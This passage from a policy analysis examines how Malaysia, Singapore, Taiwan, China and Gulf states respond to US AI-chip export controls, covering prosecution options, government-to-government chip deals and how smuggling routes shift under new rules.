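Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the US rule and asking US officials how the country's companies could keep "trusted access" to chips, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore's prime minister has separately called US claims about excess capacity in Singapore "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

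Malaysia's position changed quickly. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally asked for one. Three days later, Teoh reports, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and that it had not cleared any company. After the United States announced the new rule, Johari told data centres to comply with it and asked the US government to clarify the licensing requirements and what the rule meant for services to third parties (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*).

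The United States also blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November. Malaysia then told the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with any of the seven, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The Entity List mainly stops a company from getting more controlled goods, but an instruction like this from a host government can also deprive it of the data centre where its existing chips run.

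On 1 December Johari asked the US government for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips. He told parliament that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The list would also help the Malaysian government track shipments in a public registry.

Johari has a point, because the United States and Nvidia hold records that Malaysia lacks. The Commerce Secretary can release confidential licence information in the national interest. But Malaysia could collect many of the names itself by requiring importers to register or by asking the 117 projects for inventories. The American list would be most useful for checking those answers, since a company that had sold its chips might leave them out of its inventory.

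Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, limited the cooperation on the same day. He accepted American conditions on chips that US companies make in Malaysia but refused any that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets. His remarks don't settle much about resale, because the November rule covers chips delivered to Malaysia and he was talking about chips made there. He has since told two ministers to assess the effect of the US restrictions on Malaysia's semiconductor industry, according to CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

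### Why a government may not enforce American controls

A court can convict someone only under its own country's law. If Singapore's parliament has not made it a crime to send an H100 to China, Singapore's police cannot act on a breach of the EAR. Parliament could pass such a law, but there are several reasons it might not want to.

American export rules change often. A country whose criminal law followed the EAR would have banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in August, without its parliament voting on either change. China also claims control over the reexport of some Chinese goods, and a government that automatically enforced American reexport controls would find it harder to refuse to enforce China's.

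A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argues that Taiwan's government should review companies that the United States put on its export control lists before 2022, to close gaps in Taiwan's own controls. The researcher adds that Taiwan should not adopt every U.S. listing automatically.

Malaysia also has a financial interest in data centres, which accounted for 43.9% of all the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Running the 95 H100 servers that reach the new US threshold for remote access takes only about 1 megawatt, so many operators could be affected even if AI chips use a small part of that capacity. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for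 new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months.

Stricter enforcement might nevertheless be in Malaysia's interest. One banker said that no lender would finance a company under US investigation. A credible Malaysian system could reassure lenders and might persuade the US government to grant licences faster, although the November rule doesn't guarantee this.

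### Charges of fraud and false declaration

Prosecutors can often charge ordinary crimes instead, such as fraud or making a false customs declaration. If a buyer tells a supplier that servers will stay in Malaysia but plans to send them elsewhere, that can be fraud regardless of where the servers go or what the EAR require. These charges punish lying, so a government can bring them without taking a side between the United States and China.

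In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people accused of illegally exporting AI servers to China. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that the charges include breach of trust, because breaking US export controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the accused, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

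Fraud charges can be hard to prove. Singapore's police had to establish that the servers had gone somewhere other than the declared destination, and the evidence was abroad. If one of the supplier's senior staff knew who the real buyer was, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, the defence may also argue that the supplier wasn't deceived.

Some sellers don't need to lie, which is a more basic problem for tracking resale. Suppose a dealer in Taiwan owns 20 used servers, describes them accurately on the customs form and sells them to a buyer in China. Because the dealer has deceived nobody and breached no duty to an employer, a prosecutor may have nothing to charge unless the sale required a permit for the goods or the buyer. A permit rule like Malaysia's would cover this sale, at least when the servers cross the border, but fraud laws would not.

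### China

Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that restricted Nvidia chips are generally legal to buy and resell in China as long as the importer has paid the border tariffs. So an American investigator who traces a smuggled server to Shenzhen can't expect the local police to treat its owner as a suspect.

China has its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, mainly that it wants to build up domestic chipmakers. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In October, the newspaper reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia imports, including smuggled ones.

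Chinese customs could do more to reduce smuggling than any American agency, because its officers can inspect goods as they arrive. But Beijing is enforcing its own industrial policy and can relax the checks when it wants more chips. The checks also did not stop the universities and research institutions in the C4ADS contracts from buying restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, even though the government has more influence over them than over most private buyers.

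Chinese critics object to the American licensing system itself. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that under the draft tiers the Commerce Department withdrew in March, the review of medium-sized orders would have become "a largely one-way transparency requirement". Buyers would have had to disclose the purpose of a data centre, its business model, the customers renting its computing power and even the design of their AI models. US officials might then have claimed the right to inspect the servers and read their operating logs.

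The article cites Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300 chips. Under the draft, the US government could have scrutinised every site in Europe. A company in that position would risk its chip supply if it withheld customer information and its customers' trust if it shared that information.

Some of this is speculation about an unpublished rule, and China also asks foreign buyers of its rare earths for details of how they will use them. But the complaint about one-way disclosure is harder to dismiss, because governments friendly to the United States have had similar experiences. Singapore says it got little help with Super Micro's records, and Malaysia had to ask who was importing Nvidia chips. If Washington shared more of what it collects, that would weaken the Chinese argument and help these governments find missing chips.

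### Chip deals between governments

For very large purchases, the United States can negotiate terms with the buyer's government as well as with the company. In May 2025 the UAE agreed with the United States to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against the diversion of US technology. That November the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. If the chips were GB300s, 35,000 of them would have the same TPP as about 133,000 H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for all the servers that Super Micro sold to Company-1.

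As part of the wider bargain, which also covered tracking, the UAE accepted the removal of Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official quoted in the same article, said the March draft's worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security.

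These deals give a host government a strong reason to watch its companies, since a diversion by one of them could endanger the country's next shipment. They are easier to enforce than a general rule because the buyers are few and well known. However, the full terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a buyer that sells its old chips in five years must report the sale, or whether the next owner would have the same duties. A deal that covers only the original buyer would do little to change the second-hand market.

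Trade agreements cover more companies but depend on later legislation. Taiwan's planned alignment comes from one such agreement. Malaysia promised to align with US export controls in another, signed in October 2025, but a year later its officials still didn't know who was importing the chips.

### Does the trade move to another country?

Smugglers can respond to a new rule by changing their route, and some evidence suggests they can do so fairly easily. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China by three routes: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Officials stopped another 56 servers from leaving Taiwan. If the allegations are right, a crackdown in Indonesia alone would have left the defendants with two other routes they already knew.

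However, a new route may work only for small orders, which would make it much less useful to a buyer who wants thousands of chips. AP reported that some of the defendants set up a company in Japan, which helped to move only eight servers. According to the prosecutors' document, purchases of more than eight high-end servers require an on-site check by company staff, so the defendants may have kept the number at eight to avoid one.

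Malaysian customs said that the 30 servers seized in October 2026 had gone through Malaysia to avoid restrictions at the next destination. The seizure came 15 months after Malaysia introduced its permit, so the rule had not deterred that group. It may have deterred others, but seizures can't show this because they only involve groups that still use Malaysia.

A made-up example shows why displacement matters so much. Suppose 40% of diverted chips pass through one country, new checks there stop half of them, and three-quarters of the stopped trade finds another route. The total falls by

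0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%

The country itself would record a 50% drop and could reasonably call its policy a success. If only a quarter of the stopped trade moved to other routes, the total would fall by 15%. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of shipments by route before and after a country tightened its rules, so the share that actually moves is unknown. Epoch AI's estimates can't be used to work it out, because they cover the whole trade and their ranges are far too wide to show a change of this size.

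The United States apparently expects some activity to move to other countries, since its November rule covers four neighbouring Southeast Asian countries. This should make it harder to move a large operation from Malaysia to Thailand, for example. But the rule does not cover Japan or the Philippines, and lawful business may move as well as smuggling. A cloud company can lawfully build its next data centre in a country without a licence requirement, but its chips will eventually reach the second-hand market there, possibly under a government that does not require permits for used servers.
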